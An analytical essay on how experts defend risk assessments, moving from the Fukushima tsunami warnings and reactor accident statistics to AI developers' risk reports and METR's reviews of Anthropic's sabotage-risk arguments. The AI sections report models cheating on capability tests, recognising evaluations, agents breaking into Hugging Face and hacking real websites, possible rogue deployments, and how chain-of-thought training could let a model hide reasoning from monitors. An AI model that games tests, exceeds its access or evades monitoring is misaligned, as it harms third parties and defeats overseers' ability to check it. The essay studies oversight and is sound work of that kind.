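In 2008, during a safety review of all Japanese plants, TEPCO's engineers calculated that the fault behind a destructive tsunami of 1896 would produce a 15.7-metre wave if it lay off Fukushima. Japan Press Weekly (2025), a Communist Party paper, reports that the Supreme Court's ruling cited this figure, and World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* confirms that TEPCO received an estimate of over 15 metres that year. The engineers presented their result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. A sea wall would have taken about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. In July, Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the 2002 evaluation was reliable. NISA first learned of the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

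The study is a plausible example of what Rayner called diversion. Asking a professional society to examine a disputed assumption is reasonable, but TEPCO took no precautions while it waited.

The evaluation should have worried even managers who mostly disbelieved it. Downer reports that an often-cited estimate before 2011 was one severe accident per 100,000 years of a reactor's operation, or 0.03% over 30 years. The government's 6% was 200 times higher. If TEPCO's managers had given the evaluation only a one-in-20 chance of being right, they would still have had to put the chance of such an earthquake at 0.3%, ten times the supposed risk of an accident from all causes. (This assumes that the resulting flood would melt a core.)

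In 2009, Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist at a government research institute, sat on a panel reviewing Fukushima's earthquake safety for NISA. He asked why TEPCO had left out the Jogan earthquake of 869, whose tsunami had carried sand far inland. A TEPCO representative answered that the historical damage did not seem to have been great. NISA said a later report would cover tsunamis, and the panel approved the interim report in July. TEPCO had still not submitted the later report by March 2011.

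Downer cites evidence that tsunamis like Jogan's occur about every thousand years. TEPCO calculated that a repeat of Jogan would produce waves of about nine metres, high enough to swamp the seawater pumps on the shore but not to reach the ground where the reactors stood. Okamura was right that the review had omitted a serious hazard, but a company that prepared only for a repeat of Jogan might still have lost the plant.

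### The charge of regulatory capture

An independent inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was "man-made" and that TEPCO had captured its regulators, meaning that they had come to serve the industry they were supposed to control. According to the inquiry, TEPCO knew more about its plants than NISA did and used this advantage to delay or weaken new rules. Both also had reasons to avoid admitting that existing plants needed improvement, since an admission could help residents who were suing to close a plant and could force expensive shutdowns.

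NISA also belonged to the trade ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Yukio Edano, the trade minister, told an inquiry in 2012 that the regulator had rejected international standards for disaster response because it feared that adopting them "would undermine public trust". An agency that reasons this way will find it hard to accept any critique, because every improvement implies that the plant was less safe before. In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a regulator outside the trade ministry.

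Regulatory capture explains NISA's conduct in 2002 fairly well, because the agency asked the right question and gave up when the company resisted. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because not all the experts on Okamura's panel worked for the industry, yet they approved the interim report. Seismologists also genuinely disagreed. An independent regulator might also have hesitated over the evaluation, but it would have had less reason to let the company decide.

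### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the 2002 evaluation was credible enough to require action. In the only criminal case, three former TEPCO executives, including Muto, were tried over the deaths of 44 people, mainly hospital patients who died in the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. CNIC, a citizens' group critical of nuclear power, reports in its *News Watch* that the court doubted the evaluation could be "considered objectively reliable". The group complains that the court overlooked testimony that the executives had delayed and rejected protective measures which a company committee had already approved. The High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023 (The Standard, *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*).

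The Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final in March 2025. According to Newsday, it held that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* quotes the court's finding that the evaluation would not have led people to recognise "the realistic possibility of a giant tsunami".

TEPCO's shareholders had meanwhile sued the executives for the company's losses. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found four of the five defendants responsible, as Fortune (2022) reported, and ordered them to pay 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that award in June 2025. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the reason was again that the tsunami was not foreseeable. The High Court noted that other official bodies, such as the Central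 Disaster Prevention Council, had not used the evaluation in their planning, and thought the executives' inaction understandable.

Yet in June 2022, in a case about whether the state should compensate evacuees, the Supreme Court had accepted as reasonable a tsunami calculation based on the same evaluation, according to JAIF, an industry association. The state still won, because the majority thought that a sea wall designed for the calculated wave would not have stopped the actual one, which was larger and came from a different direction.

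These rulings are easier to reconcile if we compare the measures the evaluation was supposed to justify. The judges in the criminal trial asked whether it was strong enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant until new defences were ready. A shutdown would have been very costly, so they demanded strong evidence. The District Court in the shareholders' case considered a much cheaper measure, fitting watertight doors to the buildings that housed the electrical equipment. As Rudner argued, how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a warning can justify fitting doors even if it is too weak to justify closing a plant.

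The courts were also deciding whether to hold individuals liable, so the executives' acquittal does not show that the plant's safety assessment was sound. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the tsunami, the people who wrote the assessment had even less reason to be confident that they had listed every serious danger.

### Four defences of the assessment

After the accident, nuclear authorities in other countries had to explain why people should still trust their assessments. Downer sorted their arguments into four "defences". He thinks each contains some truth, but that together they let experts disown any accident.

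In what he calls the *interpretive* defence, defenders argue that the assessment did not fail. The American Nuclear Society said that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'", given that the plant's designers had not considered a natural disaster on such a scale. David King, formerly the British government's chief scientific adviser, said that the plants the tsunami hit had "acted as they were meant to". The tsunami was outside Fukushima's design basis, the set of events that a plant must withstand.

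This defence is legitimate for engineers who built the plant correctly to a specification somebody else gave them. It also works when the safety systems confine a failure, as the containment building did at Three Mile Island. Downer objects that choosing the design basis is part of assessing the plant. If the basis excludes a wave that later hits the plant, the assessment was wrong, even if the engineers did the rest of the calculation well.

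Others accepted that Fukushima's assessment had failed but denied that this mattered for other plants. The columnist George Monbiot, a supporter of nuclear power, called Fukushima "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features". Downer calls this argument the *relevance* defence. It is sound if the difference between the plants would have prevented the accident, as an inland site would have, and if somebody has checked that the other plant differs in that respect.

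But Fukushima's reactors were an American design, which 23 reactors in the United States still used. Regulators in several countries had repeatedly reassessed that design with newer methods and approved it. In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia also exceeded what the North Anna plant's designers had allowed for. Downer adds that experts have used this argument before and been wrong. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a meltdown like Three Mile Island's was "practically impossible" in the Chernobyl type of reactor because of its design. After the Chernobyl disaster three years later, Western officials called it "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident".

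The *compliance* defence is that people broke the rules. A 2012 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, listed mistakes by TEPCO and its regulator and concluded that the accident "does not reveal a previously unknown fatal flaw associated with nuclear power". This argument can be fair. If an assessment openly assumes that operators test the generators every month, and the operators stop doing so, the assessment was not wrong about the generators.

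Downer replies that people in every organisation sometimes break rules, so an assessment that ignores this is as wrong as one that miscounts earthquakes. Rules also leave gaps that operators must fill with their own judgement. Rule-breaking distorts the estimate most when the official risk is tiny. Suppose that 98% of plants follow the rules and each has a core melt once in 100,000 years, while 2% ignore an important rule and each has one every 1,000 years. The average rate is then about three core melts per 100,000 years of plant operation, three times the official figure, and two thirds of the risk comes from the plants that break the rule.

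The remaining defence, *redemption*, is that the experts have found the mistake and fixed it. After its own review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that its assessments "do not adequately weigh the risk" to emergency generators, and began to revise them. A responsible profession should do this, and the defence is a good one if outsiders can verify the repair and the experts have also looked for similar mistakes. Downer doubts that the repairs went far enough, since the NRC approved two new reactors in Georgia in 2012 without a binding commitment to apply its lessons from Fukushima. The commission's chairman voted against the approval for that reason. Downer's more basic objection is that experts who fix one error still don't know how many are left.

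The interpretive and compliance defences also conflict, so a defender of risk assessment can use either but should not use both. If the wave was unforeseeable, TEPCO broke no rule by failing to foresee it, and the rules themselves were inadequate. If TEPCO was negligent, the wave was foreseeable and the assessment should have included it. The courts' view of the executives therefore supports the interpretive defence and weakens the compliance defence, while the parliamentary inquiry's findings do the opposite.

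### Why one accident cannot refute a method

The French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no observation refutes a theory by itself, because scientists always test a theory together with other assumptions. A failed prediction means only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. Downer gives the example of an amateur who measures the boiling point of water as 98°C. The amateur has assumed that the water is pure and the thermometer accurate, and a faulty thermometer is much more likely than a mistake in the textbooks.

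An assessment of a reactor likewise combines a method with assumptions about the local hazards, the equipment and the staff. After an accident, the assessment's defenders can always keep the method and blame one of the assumptions. Kuhn's reason for keeping a paradigm applies here too, so they are not necessarily being evasive. Downer agrees, but he sides with the philosopher Karl Popper that experience must sometimes be allowed to disprove an idea.

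The thermometer example suggests how to tell a good excuse from a bad one. An amateur who blames the thermometer can measure again with a better one. If the second and third thermometers also show 98°C, the excuse becomes much less plausible. For reactors, the nearest equivalent is to compare the accidents experts predicted with those that happened across the whole industry.

### Predicted and observed core melts

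By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years in total. At one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents was

14,500 ÷ 100,000 = 0.145

Core melts had occurred at three plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate had been right for all reactors, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about one in 2,200. Rasmussen's older figure of one in 20,000 puts the same chance at about 4%.

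The observed rate depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Number by 2011 | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with a core melt and a large release of radioactivity | 2 | 7,250 |
| Plants with a core melt | 3 | about 4,800 |
| Reactors with a core melt, counting Fukushima as three | 5 | 2,900 |

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) quotes published accident rates of one in 3,000 reactor-years and between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600. A rate of one in 1,300 implies about eleven accidents, so it must include less serious ones. Fukushima should count as three meltdowns when estimating how many reactors will melt, but the three are not independent evidence for testing the predicted rate, because one wave caused them all. Even the lowest rate in the table is about 14 times the predicted rate.

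Excluding accidents makes a bigger difference. If a defender leaves out Chernobyl and all reactors of its type, because Western regulators never approved that design, about 14,000 reactor-years and two accidents remain. The chance of at least two accidents at the predicted rate is then about one in 110. If the defender also leaves out Japan because of its earthquakes and weak regulator, 12,500 reactor-years remain, and Three Mile Island is the only accident. The chance of at least one accident at the predicted rate is then 12%, so the estimate no longer looks bad.

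Each exclusion has a plausible reason, but the defender chose both after the accidents. To exclude Japan fairly, the defender would have had to do so before 2011, when, as Downer notes, the country had a first-class reputation for managing complex engineering. He also points out that if accidents at other plants are irrelevant to a reactor's safety, those plants' years without accidents are irrelevant too.

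Since 2011, power reactors have run for roughly 6,000 more reactor-years without a core melt. This supports the redemption defence only mildly, because there would be a 29% chance of such a record by luck even if accidents still occurred at the earlier rate of one plant per 4,800 reactor-years.

The record is even less useful for judging the newest designs. Downer and Ramana observe that claims of more than a million reactor-years between catastrophic failures are now common. Confirming such a claim with 95% confidence would take about three million reactor-years without an accident, or 7,500 years with 400 reactors. Accidents at older plants do not directly refute the claim, since a new design may be safer, but they show that far less extreme estimates have been badly wrong.

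### A reply from the nuclear industry

William Collins, who writes that he spent his working life in the British nuclear industry, replied at length to Downer's 2013 paper in *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (Collins, 2022). He asks why Downer accuses the nuclear industry in particular of disowning its failures. Bridges and dams that collapse also had approved designs, he argues, and engineers respond by finding the cause and improving the next design. His example is the Banqiao dam in China, which engineers had designed for a once-in-1,000-years flood, according to a state newspaper. In 1975 a larger flood destroyed it and other dams, killing about 230,000 people by his figures. China later rebuilt the dam, and nobody concluded that engineers should stop assessing dams.

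He thinks it unfair to classify investigation and repair as excuses. In his account, safety reviews after Fukushima gave Britain mobile pumps and generators it had lacked, and he accepts that adding them was a tacit admission of earlier weakness. He also finds it preposterous that Downer describes accident frequencies as calculated "to seven decimal places". An engineer who writes 10⁻⁷ is giving a rough magnitude, and would not usually claim that even the first digit is accurate.

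On the main technical question, though, Collins largely agrees with Downer. He puts the observed rate of meltdowns above one in 10,000 reactor-years, more than 100 times the rate claimed for new designs. He does not believe that anyone can calculate probabilities as low as one in a million, because nobody can list every way an accident might happen. He guesses that the limit is around one in 10,000. He would keep the assessments because they help engineers decide, for example, how many pumps a plant needs. He criticises the industry for presenting the totals as more certain than they are, but thinks that a frightened public pushed it into doing so by demanding absolute assurances.

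Collins is right that an accident does not discredit a whole branch of engineering, and the comparison with dams is a good reply to anyone who would abandon nuclear power simply because an assessment failed. Neither point supports the figure of one in a million, which he has given up himself. Public pressure may explain why experts exaggerate, but governments use the same figures to decide how close to a city a reactor may stand and how large an evacuation to plan for. If one in 10,000 is the smallest believable figure, a country with 100 reactors should prepare for the possibility of one core melt every century.

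### Why aviation can correct its estimates

Airline safety is a problem for Downer's argument, because regulators predict extremely low failure rates for new airliners and are usually right. They require each critical system to fail less than once in a billion flight hours, which no test could demonstrate. They say they combine component tests with calculations, much as reactor assessors do.

Downer argues that the predictions are accurate because of experience with earlier aircraft, not because of these tests and calculations. A new airliner closely resembles older ones that have flown for millions of hours, so regulators can check how often those failed and whether the changes are small. Manufacturers avoid unfamiliar technology even when it would save them money. They put computerised flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after air forces had used them for decades.

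Regulators can quickly discover that a risk estimate is wrong when the technology is used often. If they expect one crash in ten million flights and the true rate is ten times higher, airlines making 30 million flights a year will have about 30 crashes in the first year instead of three. If they expect one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years and are wrong by the same factor, 400 reactors will have an accident every 25 years on average instead of every 250. The mistake may therefore go unnoticed until the regulators who made it have retired.

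Investigators also study each crash in detail, and because aircraft are similar, their findings apply to the rest of the fleet. In the early 1950s, for instance, De Havilland Comets broke up in flight because stress had cracked the metal at the corners of their rectangular windows. The manufacturer's pressure tests had missed this, but investigators found it, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Reactors vary much more, even within one type, because builders adapt each to its site, so a detailed finding about one plant may be of little use at another.

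The designers of the supersonic airliner Concorde gave up these advantages. The aircraft had a new wing shape, new alloys and unusual landing gear, and only 14 entered service. Concorde made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000, which Downer takes as evidence that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for that, because even if the true rate had been one in a million flights, there would have been about a 5% chance of a crash in 50,000. But it is hard to say how safe Concorde was, and the same is true of reactors, which supports his argument.

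Even in aviation, people can be slow to act on the evidence. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, American regulators estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed, but they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. The safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a certain fault within a few seconds, the kind of assumption the compliance defence relies on. A second crash in March 2019 led authorities around the world to ground the aircraft. The two crashes killed 346 people, but the mistake was discovered less than two years after the first passenger flight.

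Nuclear regulators can copy part of this process by studying smaller faults, which are much more common than core melts. Records from hundreds of plants show how often a diesel generator fails to start, and assessors can correct that number within a few years. The same records contain very few cases in which one event disabled every generator at a plant. Assessors therefore have to rely on geologists like Okamura for the failure that destroyed Fukushima.

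## How AI developers respond to outside reviews of their risk reports

AI developers have begun to publish *risk reports*, in which they argue how much danger their own models pose and present the supporting evidence. Much depends on outside reviewers because most AI models are only months old when the report appears, whereas estimates of reactor risk can be compared with thousands of reactor-years of operation. The best-documented reviews are all by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and all concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

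### What a risk report argues

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first, covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It found a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

The argument resembles a fault tree without numbers. It covers nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or escaping the company's control. It rests on three general reasons for thinking them unlikely: Claude Opus 4, the main model covered, was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

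By August 2026 Anthropic had given the argument a more formal structure. For each kind of misalignment, meaning roughly that a model works in ways a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable, the risk is

chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because nobody can measure the three terms. The final rating is still a phrase such as "very low", which has no margin of error and which no accident record could clearly contradict.

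The reasons for believing a model is safe can also fail together. If three independent checks each have a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model, all three will miss it once in 8,000 times. But if there is a 2% chance that the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then, the chance that it passes all three is about 2%, or 160 times as high. METR has repeatedly raised this ability, called *evaluation awareness*.

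### Who controls the review

Anthropic invited METR to review the 2025 report, and the two organizations agreed on the terms. METR received the full text, Anthropic's internal review and answers to its questions. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse the models or were commercially sensitive. It asked METR to comment on these cuts, and METR thought they were reasonable.

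A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's review before publication. In 2025, Anthropic changed nothing. For the two reviews in 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to remove from future agreements. But METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

None of these reviews could have delayed a release, because the models were already in public use.

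### October 2025: a wrong answer about training

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Several concerned the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave that reasoning out of the text without changing its behaviour, and the monitors will find nothing.

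Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic reported the correction itself, but it would have gone uncorrected if METR had accepted the completed list without asking for details. METR could check few of the other answers as thoroughly. It had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models.

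METR's main remaining criticism was that a model might not need to write down simple bad reasoning, and that it could have learned to recognise tests without visibly reasoning about them. METR therefore thought Anthropic was overconfident about what its tests could rule out. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be difficult.

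METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and six significant objections, and the final version had nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. METR raised no critical objections and agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic answered most of the critique on its merits and did not change its conclusion.

METR recommended avoiding unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought and found Anthropic's plans promising. Anthropic was still reporting such pressure in August 2026, and Mowshowitz read this as "quite a lot" of it.

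### March 2026: two versions of one review

Anthropic sent METR a draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised its report by 3 March. METR then published reviews of both versions, which lets readers see which objections led to changes. METR recommended its review of the February draft, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), because it assessed the report as METR had first received it.

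After the revisions, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections, along with one that private correspondence had already settled. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic considered misalignment arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but not from earlier stages of training. It had also asked Anthropic to specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as testable claims.

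METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March version, still made two larger objections. The first was again evaluation awareness. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. In capability tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though its methods for detecting cheating were not identical. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities.

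Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at covert side tasks than it was, so correcting the error helped Anthropic's case. METR became slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

The risk report still concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding whether to allow a release would not have had that evidence.

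### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

The next review covered one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer measure its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so.

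Five of them had first answered differently, three saying that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same if all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%. Anthropic also followed up only the alarming answers, so nobody would have found out if three of the 11 reassuring ones had rested on a similar misunderstanding. The heading above the key question might also have encouraged reassuring answers, since it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

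Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. If AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without being fully automated. METR thought this could create the same dangers as full automation.

METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". METR's March review had repeated this error by saying that all five changed their answers, and its second review corrected it.

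METR agreed with the Opus 4.6 risk report that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any important field.

METR updated this review expecting Anthropic to correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. Those changes removed one significant objection and one minor one, but the survey's design and the gap in the argument remained problems. The conclusion was probably right, but the experts had presented weak evidence as sufficient, as the collider physicists had with their bounds. By August, Anthropic was at least estimating the speed-up, saying AI had made its research significantly faster but less than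 twice as fast.

### A pilot with four developers

In these reviews, METR assessed arguments that Anthropic had written. In February and March 2026, it also ran a pilot in which it made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

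The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact private information about itself, and METR disclosed these redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without any announcement, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth developer took part and left, or whether any refused to take part.

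Open disputes over reviews are hard to find. In one, METR complained that it had too little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

METR admits that its dependence on good relations with developers affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and was slow to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

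METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in all three reviews, but this is only weak evidence of whether it was deferential or impartial. A reviewer who always deferred to the company would agree all three times, and an impartial one who accepted 80% of such conclusions would do so about half the time. The content of the reviews is better evidence of METR's independence, since a deferential reviewer would be unlikely to write that a report's evidence was inadequate.

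### The 2026 incidents and the August report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Mowshowitz, the search found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access during an evaluation, including three in which the model hacked real websites.

The break-ins occurred in about one in 47,000 cases. A reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. Even a careful outsider can miss behaviour this rare unless somebody searches all the records.

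Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August and raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but raised it because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Senior staff had disagreed about the change. Raising the rating for this reason is close to what Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had recommended, which was to allow for the chance that the argument itself is wrong.

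Anthropic also corrected its February report. Filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running for eleven months on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors worked with the models. Anthropic's February risk assessment had omitted these platforms, much as the pump engineers' tree had omitted the flood. METR had not reviewed that report's sections on biological weapons. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

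Nobody outside Anthropic had formally reviewed the August report when it appeared. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, could have requested an external review but had not. Anthropic instead published a review by its own model, Claude, which had access to internal messages, documents and code.

The model's review called the misalignment section largely faithful but listed three faults. These included a part that was more reassuring than the record supported and the complete removal of an informative incident that Anthropic could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address two of them in more detail, but it published the report anyway. Conceding a criticism and publishing anyway is resistance by the definition in the first section, but it was mild here because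 readers could see the criticisms. A review by the company's own model is also no substitute for an outsider's, because the reviewing model probably has any blind spot that Claude models share.

Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this complaint. He welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed, but thinks the company several times conceded his objections and then left its conclusions unchanged. He thinks Anthropic still underestimates how badly evaluation awareness could undermine its tests. METR had made much the same criticism in October and March.

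### Whether the four defences appear

Downer describes four defences of risk assessment that were used after Fukushima: it did not fail, the failure is irrelevant elsewhere, somebody broke the rules, and the fault is now fixed. Some of these appear more often than others in AI developers' responses to outside reviews.

A developer's clearest response to an outside review is to say that it has fixed the faults. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to test its monitoring of agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use. It may well have done so, but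 METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, and the public, which received only a broad summary of their 61-page report, has no way to check.

Anthropic was more cautious about its own repairs. After discovering the missing filters, it wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which concedes Downer's main objection to this defence.

Experts can defend an assessment that missed an event by arguing that the event was outside its scope. Anthropic's definition of misalignment risk allows a similar defense, because it covers deliberate harm by a model but excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz objects that most of what went wrong at OpenAI was incidental damage by agents pursuing other goals. If he is right, an assessment with this scope could rate the risk correctly and still miss the next serious accident. Anthropic can reply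 that a report must define its subject, but readers who want to know the total danger also need an assessment of the excluded harms.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to build such weapons. The August version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording is more precise, and Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules. But when a company redraws a limit as its models approach it, outsiders have reason to doubt its other limits.

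Anthropic treated OpenAI's accident as relevant to its own models and searched its records. It published its own failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. A few contractors had used models without authorisation, including one of its most capable, but Anthropic did not blame only them. It also reported that many of its vendors screened their workers too weakly.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety.

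### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, therefore wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something similar.

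Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October. OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations. METR will study its largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's project is described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its terms differ from METR's at Anthropic:

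| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Limits on access | Customer data, legally privileged messages and usually model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods, with further limits for security or intellectual property |
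| Publication | No veto, and cuts only in narrow categories | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Both METR and Apollo may explain publicly how redactions affected their work. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The details of METR's terms come from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and most of Apollo's come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

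Critics objected that OpenAI had promised more access, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thought talking to employees was important because they can point out what an evaluator has missed. The mistaken answer about training pressure supports her view, since METR discovered the mistake by asking for details that were not in the documents.

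OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot but does not explain why the access is narrower than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to a voluntary agreement with the White House, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

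Anthropic offers more generous terms, but not to all its evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, for example, whereas METR and Apollo work under agreements that the developers accepted voluntarily. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about new models. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will not end before about March 2027, so nobody can yet say how the company will respond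 to an unwelcome finding.

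## How AI researchers respond to critiques of forecasts and safety findings

AI companies' risk reports rely partly on research done elsewhere, such as forecasts of how quickly AI will improve and experiments on whether models deceive the people testing them. Some critics think this research exaggerates the danger from AI. Others complain that most AI researchers have never properly considered the danger, or that they worry about the wrong one. Much of the argument takes place on public forums, where concessions and changes of mind stay visible.

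### The forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The group supported its dates with a computer model that estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

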